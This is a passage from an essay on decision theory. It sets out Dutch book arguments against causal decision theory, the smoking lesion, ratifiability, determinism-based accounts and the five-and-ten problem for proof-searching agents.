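A CDT agent therefore buys a box, and the seller makes 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller's valuation, because he now treats his purchase as evidence about what she predicted.

The seller can still profit if she is right only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes but loses 5.5 cents on average.

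A Dutch book requires a certain loss, so an average loss isn't enough, and the meaning of "expected" is itself in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a day to the game. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict his answer to this, and he can't bind himself on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if she offers him one. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He has now lost money for certain, although he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

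An EDT agent that expected to switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the fault is in Tuesday's reasoning. To answer the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer, Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outsider make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller never looks inside.

### Randomising, staying undecided and playing safe

A buyer who chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict has an even chance of getting a full box, and he gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the box that looks best, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT just as closely but loses money. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes when she sees one, which gives a causal reasoner a reason not to toss it. And if the buyer is a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, it can't choose unpredictably.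 Requiring a CDT agent to be unpredictable would mean that no such program could follow CDT, a conclusion that Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

Some causal theorists would allow the buyer to choose only a ratifiable action, one that still looks best by counterfactual expectation once he supposes that he has chosen it. Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable action, because if he supposes that he has chosen either box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he has declined, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, says that an agent with no ratifiable option must remain undecided, and that some process below the level of rational choice may then select the act. The agent then can't be accused of choosing badly, but he can still lose money. If the seller can predict the process, he loses 25 cents on every box it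 makes him buy, and on Monday he still has reason to pay 20 cents to avoid that.

The buyer might also decline because he is risk-averse. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who had argued that CDT takes a risky option in unstable cases where it is rational to take a safe one. Solomon shows that CDT does so only if it is risk-neutral. Declining is the safe option in Adversarial Offer, so the reply seems to carry over. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer gives an even chance of winning only the weight that a risk-neutral buyer would give to a 25% chance. He then values the better box at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But this caution doesn't protect him if the seller predicts well enough to offer a larger prize. A seller who is right 90% of the time can raise the prize to $5. The cautious buyer then values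 the better box at $0.25 or more and buys it, and the seller makes 50 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer with several probability distributions instead of one. Box 1 is probably empty on one of his distributions, and box 2 is probably empty on another. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he declines both boxes, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the agreement requirement assumes a single number c(a) for each action, which he no longer has, so it doesn't apply to him.

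### Where does the uncertainty about one's own action come from?

Demski's Dutch book requires P(a) to be above zero, but a causal reasoner takes the action with the highest c(a). Whether it loses money depends on why it would be unsure which action that is.

Suppose a random mechanism sometimes overrides the agent's choice so that it tries every action. In the example, the agent chooses "b and sell", where b is some other action, but 10% of the time the mechanism makes it take a instead. The other 90% of the time, the agent loses 0.2. When the mechanism makes it take a, it doesn't get to choose whether to sell, so it still holds B, which cost 0.4 and pays 6 on average, for an average gain of 5.6. Its overall average is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.38, so the bookie loses money on average. Letting the agent decide about the sale even when the mechanism overrides it doesn't help the bookie.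 The agent would keep B, because c(a) describes what would happen if it chose a deliberately and doesn't apply when it chose b and got a by accident.

The agent may instead be unsure because it expects news before it acts. Its counterfactual expectation may then change between the two offers. If B pays the old c(a) minus U, keeping it need not be worth zero under the new c(a), so the agent has no general reason to sell. If B instead uses the value of c(a) at the moment of choice, the agent won't buy it, because at that moment it will know which action it is taking, the two expectations for that action will agree, and B will be worthless.

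Demski has two replies. One is that CDT is meant to apply to any agent, including one that a random mechanism sometimes overrides. Such an agent may avoid the loss, but CDT still recommends selling alongside every action, and an agent that followed this recommendation completely would be sure to lose money. This reply gives up the claim that the agent itself loses money, leaving only an objection to what CDT recommends.

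The other reply is better. A deterministic agent may not know what it will do because it hasn't finished working it out. For instance, a logical inductor is generally uncertain of its own prices, so it may not know which action has the highest expectation. This uncertainty requires neither a random mechanism nor outside information. But c(a) must stay the same from one offer to the next, even though the agent may still be calculating.

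### Can the bets change the action?

A bet on an agent's own action can give the agent a reason to take that action. If buying B made the agent more likely to take a, or changed what it expected from a, the prices in the example would be wrong. Demski's construction limits this problem because, at the moment of choice, the agent considers B worthless under every action and the buy-back is worth 0.2 under every action, so neither favours one action over another. He adds that the bookie can shrink all the stakes, say by a factor of a thousand, until they matter less than anything else in the decision.

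Demski concedes that this is not fully convincing. Small stakes can decide between two actions that are exactly tied, as they are in Death in Damascus. An agent might also refuse a bet because it believes that accepting would cause something terrible. He therefore stipulates that the bets don't affect anything else. Other Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, as when someone bets on an election in which she also votes and the bet is assumed not to change the result. The stipulation is harder to grant for an embedded agent that other agents predict, because they may well respond to the bets it accepts. But Demski's argument needs only one possible situation in which the bets are independent, so defenders of CDT would have to explain why no such situation could arise.

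A variant of Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example tests whether the argument works outside Damascus. An agent can go left, for a utility of 0, or right, for −10. Being hit by a cosmic ray lowers its utility by another 1,000. The agent almost never goes right unless a ray has disturbed it, so c(right) = −10 but e(right) = −1,010.

A critic tried the 2019 method on this case. To exploit the gap, the bookie has to get the agent to go right, perhaps by offering a side bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has hit it. Going right with the bet is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which beats going left. But because going right is now the sensible choice, it no longer suggests a ray hit, and the gap disappears. The critic concluded that the method works against CDT in Death in Damascus but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

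Demski answered with tiny bets in the opposite order. Suppose that one time in a million, a ray hits the agent and sends it right. Before the decision, the agent pays one millionth of a unit of utility for a bet that pays 2 if a ray hits it and it goes right. It accepts this price because the bet is worth about two millionths. During the decision, the bookie offers the agent a tenth of a millionth for a promise to pay 2 in the same event. The agent plans to go left, and its counterfactual reasoning implies that the event can't happen if it does, so it accepts. The two bets cancel, and the agent has lost nine tenths of a millionth. The stakes are far too small to make going right attractive. The 2020 version also places the first bet before the decision and offers the second during it.

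Making the bets tiny answers the objection that betting changes the decision, but the agent can still question whether it has lost anything. If a ray takes over before the agent can agree to the sale, the agent still holds the earlier bet and collects 2, much as the agent with the random override gained from B. One could also count the output of the agent's decision procedure as its action and the ray as part of the environment. This removes the gap between the two expectations if the ray strikes after the procedure has finished, because choosing right is then no sign of a ray. The gap remains if the ray corrupts the procedure itself. An embedded agent's procedure runs on circuits that a ray can hit, so the agent can't always treat the ray as separate from its action.

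### Choosing by a number without believing it

CDT is a rule for making decisions, so a causal reasoner may not need to treat c(a) as a belief. It might use c(a) to choose an action but price every bet by its ordinary probabilities, even in the middle of a decision. It would then value B at 0.6 throughout and never sell it for 0.2.

However, selling B is part of the decision. The agent has to compare "a and keep B" with "a and sell B", and under CDT it compares options by counterfactual expectation. If it used c(a) for the action and e(a) for the bet, it would be applying two rules to one choice, even though U is the same quantity in both places. It would also need some way of telling which consequences of an action count as bets. The objection does show that timing matters, because B looks worthless to the agent only while it is choosing. If the bookie offered the same 0.2 a moment before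 the agent began to choose, the agent would turn it down. If the bookie waited until the agent had taken a, the agent would value B at 6.

One could defend this switch by arguing that an agent considering a supposes that it will take a, and may revise its valuation accordingly. Demski answers that considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it, and that the agent observes nothing between the offers. He adds that learning would not justify the loss anyway. People often buy something, learn more and sensibly sell it at a loss, but not regardless of what they learn. If the agent will value B at zero whichever action it settles on, its earlier valuation should have been an average of those zeros, but it was 0.6.

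Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the guaranteed losses to the same switch. When choosing an action, a CDT agent ignores what the action indicates about things it doesn't cause, but after acting, the agent uses that evidence in its later decisions. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the actions they are considering, one that lets them disregard connections any observer can see.

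### Must an agent's choices fit together over time?

Someone who follows CDT may ask why Monday's valuation and Tuesday's should match. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box before the Predictor examines the participant, and taking both boxes afterwards. Most decision theorists don't find this damning, because the participant can affect what goes into the opaque box only before the examination. When both boxes are transparent, EDT's advice changes in a similar way, from committing to one box before the participant sees the contents to taking both once she has seen them.

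Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these examples but point out that in their own, the buyer neither loses influence over the boxes nor learns anything about them between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction was made on Sunday. The only change is that Tuesday's choice is now the present one.

Schwarz shows that a mismatch between plans and single choices isn't always a defect. In one of his cases, an agent faces an opaque box and an empty transparent box. The opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. The agent may take one box, take both, or toss a coin to decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin lands. The agent must then bet on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes the agent would take. A bet that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

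If a causal reasoner must choose a complete plan, its only stable choice is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. This is worth $125 on average if the box is full and $25 if it is empty, and the two cases are equally likely. Schwarz argues that if it makes the two choices separately, it should take one box and then bet on the predictor, which guarantees $125. It does better when it can't plan, because an agent that can plan is likely to find less in the box. So a plan can be rational even if a rational agent would not carry it out step by step.

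Schwarz's case is a good reason not to demand consistency for its own sake, because the agent that chooses separately comes out ahead. That reason doesn't apply in the Monday case, where the agent pays $0.20 to avoid a purchase it was free to refuse, and so gets nothing for its money. A version of CDT that followed the best plan from Monday would keep the $0.20, but it would still buy a losing box if the seller made no offer on Monday and just turned up on Tuesday.

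A harder case for defenders of CDT comes from Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, and Gallow and Schwarz discussed it in September 2021. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. It may then keep its box or pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. A perfect predictor has left the box that the agent will end up with empty, put $100 in the one after it and put a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose the agent has taken A and gives probability x to keeping it:

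c(keep A) = x × $0 + (1 − x) × (−$100) = $100x − $100

c(swap for B) = x × ($100 − $60) + (1 − x) × (−$60) = $100x − $60

Swapping looks $40 better whatever x is, and the other boxes work the same way. So the agent always swaps and ends up having paid $60 for an empty box.

Gallow says that such results look damning but urges caution. He thinks causal theorists need a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one, and that this account will let them avoid the inconsistency. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses Gallow's paper and the Monday offer as two apparent problems for CDT. In reply to Gallow, he again appeals to indecision, arguing that no plan is ratifiable, so the agent should stay undecided or randomise. If the predictor can't foresee the outcome, Schwarz thinks the agent should keep its box. If the predictor can foresee it, he agrees that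 CDT requires the swap, and he calls the case "still worrying".

These losses are especially uncomfortable given the argument people make for taking both boxes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by Ahmed, states the principle behind that argument, which is that nobody should knowingly pick an act when they can identify another that would leave them better off. Ahmed claims that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Taking A and paying to swap it for B is plainly worse than taking B, and paying on Monday is plainly worse than refusing twice. A causal theorist can reply that the agent never faces the whole sequence as one choice, and that it does the best it can at each step. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the simple idea that one should never knowingly end up with less money than one could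 have had.

### What the betting argument establishes

Demski's argument supports the claim that the two expectations should agree for any action the agent gives positive probability just before it decides. It assumes that the bets change neither the agent's actions nor its other expectations, that c(a) stays the same between the offers, and that the agent decides about the later bet as part of the same choice. None of these assumptions is absurd, and an agent that meets them but has differing expectations will lose money and get nothing in return. The best reply for a defender of CDT is to reject the last assumption or to say that small losses on improbable actions are tolerable.

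The argument doesn't show which expectation is mistaken. The agent in the example could protect itself from this bookie equally well by lowering c(a) from 10 to 4 or by raising e(a) from 4 to 10.

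## When the two expectations disagree, which one should change?

Suppose the agent in the bookie example has another option, b, for which both expectations are 7. Action a still has c(a) = 10 and e(a) = 4. The agent takes b if it lowers c(a) to 4, but takes a if it raises e(a) to 10. The agreement requirement allows either change, so it doesn't settle which action the agent should take.

The agent is less free to change e(a) than the other expectation, because e(a) comes from its world model. If that model is well calibrated, the agent really does average 4 when it takes a, so it can't replace the 4 with a 10 for convenience. But it can learn something about itself that changes both numbers. If it finds out why it leans towards a, choosing a may give it no further evidence, and the two expectations then become equal without any separate adjustment.

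### A common cause of the act and the outcome

Suppose that some factor Z influences both what the agent does and how well things go, and that Z accounts for every connection between them apart from the act's own effects. Causal reasoning holds Z fixed and uses its ordinary probability. Conditioning treats the act as evidence about Z:

c(a) = Σ_z E(U | a, z) × P(z)

e(a) = Σ_z E(U | a, z) × P(z | a)

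The sums run over the possible values z of Z. The formulas differ only in their last terms, so they agree if P(z | a) = P(z) for every z. This holds if the agent already knows Z, because both probabilities are then 1 for the true value and 0 for the others. It also holds if the act is independent of Z.

Philosophers usually illustrate the gap with the smoking lesion, a fictional case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, draws this as a diagram with a gene in place of the lesion. Arrows run from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but none runs from smoking to cancer.

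Here is a version with invented figures. Half of all people have the lesion. It gives 90% of them an urge to smoke, and 10% of the others have the same urge for different reasons. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. So 82% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 18% of non-smokers. People with the lesion have a 50% chance of getting cancer, and nobody else gets it. Cancer lowers utility by 1,000 units, and smoking raises it by 10.

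| What the agent knows about its urge | e(smoke) | e(abstain) | c(smoke) | c(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −400 | −90 | −240 | −250 |
| It has the urge | −440 | −450 | −440 | −450 |
| It doesn't have the urge | −40 | −50 | −40 | −50 |

Before the agent examines itself, EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Once the agent knows whether it has the urge, lighting a cigarette gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking too, while CDT's recommendation stays the same. Ellery Eells's argument that reflection brings EDT into line with CDT is called the "tickle defence" because the urge is like a tickle that the agent can feel.

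Vassend argues that more sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT by holding fixed whatever confounds the act with the outcome. He adds that the difference between the two theories disappears if any justification for their probabilities is allowed. Somebody has to choose what to hold fixed, and that choice can be wrong. In the real world, an agent that held fixed the tar in its lungs would overlook much of the harm that smoking does. A defender of EDT can answer that the agent can avoid this mistake without a causal theory by conditioning on everything it knows when it chooses, which includes its urge to smoke but not the tar it has yet to inhale.

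The defence fails if the agent can't observe what drives its choices. Demski thinks the traditional story is ill-posed, because the lesion is supposed to make people smoke, yet they are also supposed to follow EDT, under which they wouldn't. He replaces it with a story about robots. Half of them love smoking and gain 10 utility from it, while the rest lose 1 if they smoke, because of the cost. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. A robot loses 100 if it is destroyed. Each robot uses its tastes to calculate what an action is worth, but its world model doesn't contain those tastes, so it can infer them only from its own behaviour.

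Suppose chance makes every robot smoke at least 1% of the time. The robots that don't enjoy smoking smoke at exactly that rate. If the smoke-lovers follow EDT, they settle at about 1.5%. At that rate, 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. It values abstaining at about −50 too, because roughly half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers. If smoke-lovers smoked more often, they would value smoking less than abstaining and would cut back.

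The smoke-lovers give up 10 units almost every time, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Under CDT, they would smoke. If a smoke-lover's world model included its tastes, both expectations would be −90 for smoking and −100 for abstaining, and it would smoke under EDT too. An agent that makes the two expectations agree by copying e into c therefore does worse here than one whose expectations agree through self-knowledge. Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but an embedded agent with a good model of its surroundings could still have a poor model of its own motives.

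### An act with no cause except the decision

Demski's general argument that CDT and EDT coincide replaces the urge with the decision. The agent chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and a random draw then selects the action. Demski assumes that the agent's probabilities fit a single causal diagram, that its strategy gives every action some chance, and that it knows which strategy it has chosen. He also assumes *implementability*, meaning that the decision is the only direct cause of the action. He calls this the hardest of his assumptions to accept.

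Under implementability, a lesion may still influence which strategy the agent decides on. But once the agent knows its strategy, d, the result of the draw tells it nothing more about the lesion:

P(z | a, d) = P(z | d)

The two formulas then give the same answer for every action. The draw works like the random assignment of patients to treatments in a medical trial.

This leads to Demski's claim that EDT takes both boxes when the Predictor knows no more than the agent. Suppose the Predictor can work out the agent's strategy but not the draw, and forecasts whichever choice is more likely. If the agent has decided to take one box with probability 99%, the opaque box is full, and the agent expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. If it has decided to take both boxes with probability 99%, the opaque box is empty, and the agent expects $0 and $1,000. Taking both boxes looks $1,000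 better either way. EDT's conditional expectations have moved to match the causal ones. (An agent that applied EDT to the strategies themselves would prefer the first.)

If the Predictor can also foresee the draw, the forecast is correlated with the action even after the agent knows its strategy, so this knowledge can't remove the gap between the two expectations. With a perfect Predictor, the conditional expectations are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. In such cases, Demski changes the counterfactuals. He suggests that the agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if conditioning on the event changes the probability the agent gives to that action. The forecast then counts as an effect of the choice, and c(one box) becomes $1,000,000.

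*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, also faults the counterfactuals. In its example, a causal reasoner named Carl imagines that his action is uncorrelated with processes that run the same decision procedure as he does. He accepts that a predictor has always been right about him, yet his counterfactuals have the predictor "inexplicably falter" over the choice he is now making. This objection is good if the predictor is perfect and Carl knows it, but weaker if the predictor relies on a lesion or a personality test, since it can then easily be wrong about a particular choice.

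Demski's rule, which he calls rough, goes too far in that second kind of case. Suppose a lesion doesn't affect people's decisions but sometimes makes their hands reach for a cigarette afterwards. Conditioning on the lesion raises the probability of smoking, so the rule requires the agent to treat the lesion, which predates the choice, as an effect of smoking and to abstain to avoid having it. The rule needs a way to distinguish a predictor from a disturbance, and probabilities alone don't provide one.

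### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who gave EDT its standard form, wanted to keep conditional expectations but still take both boxes. His proposal, the origin of ratifiability, was that an agent should choose for the person it expects to be once it has chosen. As Vassend describes it, the participant in Newcomb's problem conditions on having decided on an option, then compares the options again. Suppose that she can still slip and act against her decision, and that the Predictor can foresee the decision but not the slip.

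| Her decision | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If she has decided to take one box, taking both looks better, so only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. Brian Skyrms showed that, on a reasonable reading of Jeffrey's rule, EDT selects actions that CDT also selects once its probabilities take account of the choice. Jeffrey's proposal therefore changes e and keeps c.

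It does so by assuming implementability in another form. If the Predictor could foresee slips as well as decisions, taking one box would still be evidence of a full box after she had decided to take both, so her conditional expectation would again favour taking one box, whatever she had decided.

### Why a compromise between the theories collapses

Some philosophers have tried to keep causal reasoning but let the agent learn from the act it is considering. Andy Egan's case of the murder lesion, from 2007, makes this attractive. Mary is considering whether to shoot a dictator. She probably has good aim, but she may have a lesion that makes people want to shoot and also makes them miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a hit is worth 10, a miss costs 20 and not shooting is worth 0. Mary gives herself a 10% chance of having the lesion, but an 80% chance given that she shoots. Then:

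c(shoot) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

e(shoot) = 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14

According to CDT, Mary should shoot. Egan disagrees, although he agrees with CDT that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks the mistake is to rely on Mary's present opinion of "if I were to shoot, I would hit" instead of the opinion she will have once she learns that she is shooting.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that this advice is harder to separate from EDT than it looks. The result comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. Write a > s for "if the agent did a, s would result". If the agent does a, their assumptions make a > s true exactly when s is true. So:

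P(a > s | a) = P((a > s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

Once the agent supposes that it does a, its probability for the counterfactual becomes the ordinary conditional probability. Mary's expectation for shooting is then −14, as Egan wanted. But the same method gives the conditional expectations in Newcomb's problem, so Egan must also accept taking one box.

The proof uses the truth-preservation requirement and And-to-If, and a critic could reject And-to-If. Gibbard and Harper also assumed that for any s, either s would result from the act or not-s would. Lewis objected that this makes no sense for a fair coin that nobody tosses. He replaced outcomes with chances, using counterfactuals of the form "if the agent did a, the chance of s would be x." Fusco shows that the collapse returns in Lewis's version.

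None of this requires CDT to change c before the agent chooses. Fusco describes one reply for CDT, that Egan's argument only restates the old case for EDT, so causal theorists can reject it as they did before. She prefers another, which denies that agents should always revise their opinions of counterfactuals by conditioning. Conditioning already fails for some sentences. Someone who accepts "it might rain" should give rain a probability above zero, but if they had already ruled rain out, conditioning on any further proposition would leave it at zero. Fusco suggests that after acting, an agent should set its probability for each outcome to the chance it expected the act to give that outcome.

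Fusco's suggestion keeps c and changes what the agent believes afterwards, which seems to work badly in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a participant gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full and takes it, but hasn't opened it yet. Under Fusco's rule, applied without exceptions, she should still say 50%, although 99% of people in her position find $1,000,000. Anyone who offered her bets based on that record would make money from her. Fusco presents the proposal only as a possible starting point.

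### Beliefs that move during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) instead lets an agent's beliefs about its own act change while it deliberates. She is answering Adam Elga, who argued that no single set of probabilities lets a causal reasoner make two apparently sensible choices: betting on a well-supported theory of the laws of nature, and taking both boxes when the opaque box's contents depend on what that theory implies about the agent's action.

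Her own examples are easier to follow. You live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Let p be your probability of staying, and treat the predictor as perfect:

c(stay) = $10 × p

c(go) = $15 × (1 − p)

The conditional expectations are $10 for staying and $15 for going, whatever the value of p, so EDT recommends going. If p starts at 75%, the causal expectations are $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going, so staying looks better. As you settle on staying, p rises to 1 and c(stay) rises to $10. If p starts below 60%, going looks better, and the same process takes you to Secaucus.

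In another problem, a richer predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus if you go. This is Newcomb's problem with small stakes. Going is worth $5 more than staying whatever p is, so a causal reasoner goes, and p falls to 0. An agent that starts with the same 75% in both problems therefore stays in one and goes in the other. By the time it acts, it has different probabilities in the two problems, and Fusco argues that Elga's proof doesn't apply. If the agent faces both problems at once, the payoffs are added together. Going is then no longer guaranteed to be better whatever the predictors foresaw, so CDT isn't committed to it in advance.

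In Fusco's account, c changes and e stays fixed, but c has to match e only for the chosen act. After you settle on Secaucus in the second problem, you value staying at $0 by causal reasoning, although your conditional expectation for it is still $20. Demski's bookie can take at most P(stay) × $20 from you, which approaches zero as you become sure of going. So a causal reasoner can nearly meet the agreement requirement by becoming sure of its choice, and still take both boxes.

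In Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Fusco adapts, the agent gradually raises the probability of any act that currently looks better than average. Starting from 75%, that leads to Hoboken and $10. Fusco requires only that the final choice be ratifiable, so you may go for the $15 but don't have to. She also assumes that you can change the probabilities of your own acts at will, which is plausible for someone walking to a bus stop but less so for a program whose world model has already predicted its output.

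### Facts that determine the act

Causal reasoning also has problems when the agent believes that the past and the laws of nature determine what it does. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet that Ahmed devised. Suppose you are certain that determinism is true, and let D be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you won't raise your arm.

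| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect D, so causal reasoning holds it fixed and recommends raising your arm, which pays $9 more in either column. But D is false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, and true if you keep it down, so you win $1. The $10 and −$10 outcomes are therefore impossible. Ordinary causal counterfactuals still include them, using a small miracle that changes your action but not the past.

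Kment's remedy starts from the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, which include the past and the laws. He thinks it is wishful thinking to evaluate an act by imagining that any of these facts were different. You should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. He shows that the value of an act is then a weighted average:

value of a = w × e(a, if the unaffected facts determine whether you do a) + (1 − w) × c(a, if they don't)

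Here w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether you do a, given that they are compatible with a. If you are certain that they determine your act, you follow EDT, so c changes to match e. If you are certain that they don't, you follow CDT, and the two expectations may differ.

For anyone in between, Kment says that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the details of their beliefs. With the usual payoffs, even a small probability of determinism can be enough to favour taking one box. Suppose a participant gives determinism a 50% probability, thinks the Predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true, and is equally likely to take one box or both in either case. When she evaluates an option, she discards the deterministic worlds that rule it out, which leaves w = 1/3. Taking one box is then worth about $663,000 and taking both about $338,000. She would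 still take one box if she gave determinism only a 0.3% probability, because taking one box is better by $979,000 under EDT, while taking both is better by only $1,000 under CDT.

The account handles Ahmed's bet well, but it gives an awkward result in the smoking lesion case. A convinced determinist who hasn't yet noticed whether she has the urge must follow EDT, so she abstains, even though abstaining doesn't protect her. Once she notices whether she has the urge, she smokes either way.

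A deterministic program is in the determinist's position. Its decision doesn't affect its source code or the inputs it has already received, and these determine its output, so on Kment's account it should follow EDT. But once the program has worked out what its output will be, Kment's formula, like EDT's, gives no value for the actions the program won't take.

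## Does agreement about the action taken settle what the other actions would have done?

All three consistency requirements apply only to actions that the agent takes or might take. An agent that has worked out its own output gives every other action probability zero, so it can expect anything from those actions without breaking a requirement, and can therefore justify almost any choice.

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take action a₀ and that a₀ yields utility u₀. Give it these counterfactual expectations:

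c(a₀) = u₀

c(b) = u₀ − 1, for every other action b

The agent takes a₀ because it has the highest counterfactual expectation, so the agent's certainty was correct. The agent expects u₀ overall, so it satisfies truth preservation. Agreement applies only to a₀, and e(a₀) is also u₀, so the agent satisfies agreement too. Its expectation for a₀ is right in every round, so there is no systematic error to correct. The agent therefore meets all three requirements.

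The same argument works whether a₀ is the best action available or a terrible one, and each time the result is a consistent agent that prefers the action it takes. The one exception is an action that yields the lowest utility the agent thinks possible, which can only tie with the others because they can't look worse. Demski's bookie can't exploit this agent either, since the agent would pay nothing for a bet on an action with probability zero.

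The agreement requirement therefore fixes c(b) exactly if the agent gives b any positive probability, even one in a billion, but lets c(b) be any number if that probability is zero.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5 and believes that taking the $10 would leave it with $0. It takes the $5 and gets $5, as it expected. Because it never takes the $10, it never discovers that its belief about the $10 was wrong.

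An agent can reach this position by reasoning correctly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and the code of its universe. The universe is a short program that gives the agent 10 if it outputs 10 and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, it gets x, and if it outputs 10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

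If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic by which anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, it gets 5, and if it outputs 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y and outputs 5.
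2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't output 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence whose condition is false is true whatever follows the condition, so the second half of P is true too.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem they also prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent can also prove "if it outputs 10, it gets 10" by reading the universe's code. Both sentences are true, without contradiction, because the agent never outputs 10. The agent isn't missing any information about the bills, but its method of evaluating actions relies on the wrong one of these two true sentences.

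Someone who knows she will take the $10 might hold a similarly strange belief, that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does no harm, since she still takes the $10. The agent's belief is harmful because it is about the better action.

Whether a proof-searching agent falls into the trap can depend on the order of its search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order that they know, using an idealised device that tells them whether any given statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent's choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff it checks for each action. With the two bills, and ignoring ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff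 it checks for the $5. So it takes the $5 if the first payoffs it checks are $5 for the $5 and $0 for the $10, but it takes the $10 if the first payoff it checks for the $10 is $10.

### The same gap in game theory

Economists know this problem from games that people play repeatedly. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. His beliefs about positions the players never reach can be wrong, and however often they play, he sees nothing that contradicts them.

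Suppose a shopkeeper can stay in her village and earn $2, or open a branch in the next town. A rival there would either share the market, so that each earned $3, or start a price war that left both with nothing. She believes he would start a price war, so she stays in her village every year. In fact he would share the market, but she never learns this because she never opens the branch.

Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium puts no prior restriction on players' beliefs, so it leaves out what players could infer from knowing each other's payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine had developed a refinement that includes this information. If the shopkeeper knows that a price war would cost her rival $3, she can infer, without ever opening the branch, that he would share.

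This remedy works because learning about the rival's payoffs also tells her something about a move she has never seen him make. It is harder to apply to the agent with the two bills. That agent already knows that its universe pays 10 for an output of 10, but it lacks a rule for using this knowledge while supposing something false about itself.

Demski acknowledged the gap in 2018 under the heading "The Major Caveat". His arguments for agreement cover only actions that the agent keeps taking, no matter how long it learns. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can therefore act differently even when both are right about the value of every action they take. In the XOR blackmail problem, for instance, the EDT agent responds to a letter that the CDT agent ignores, and each correctly predicts the result of its own choice.

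### Taking any action one can prove one won't take

Vladimir Nesov suggested a fix for agents that search for proofs. Before it evaluates anything, the agent checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action. This is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

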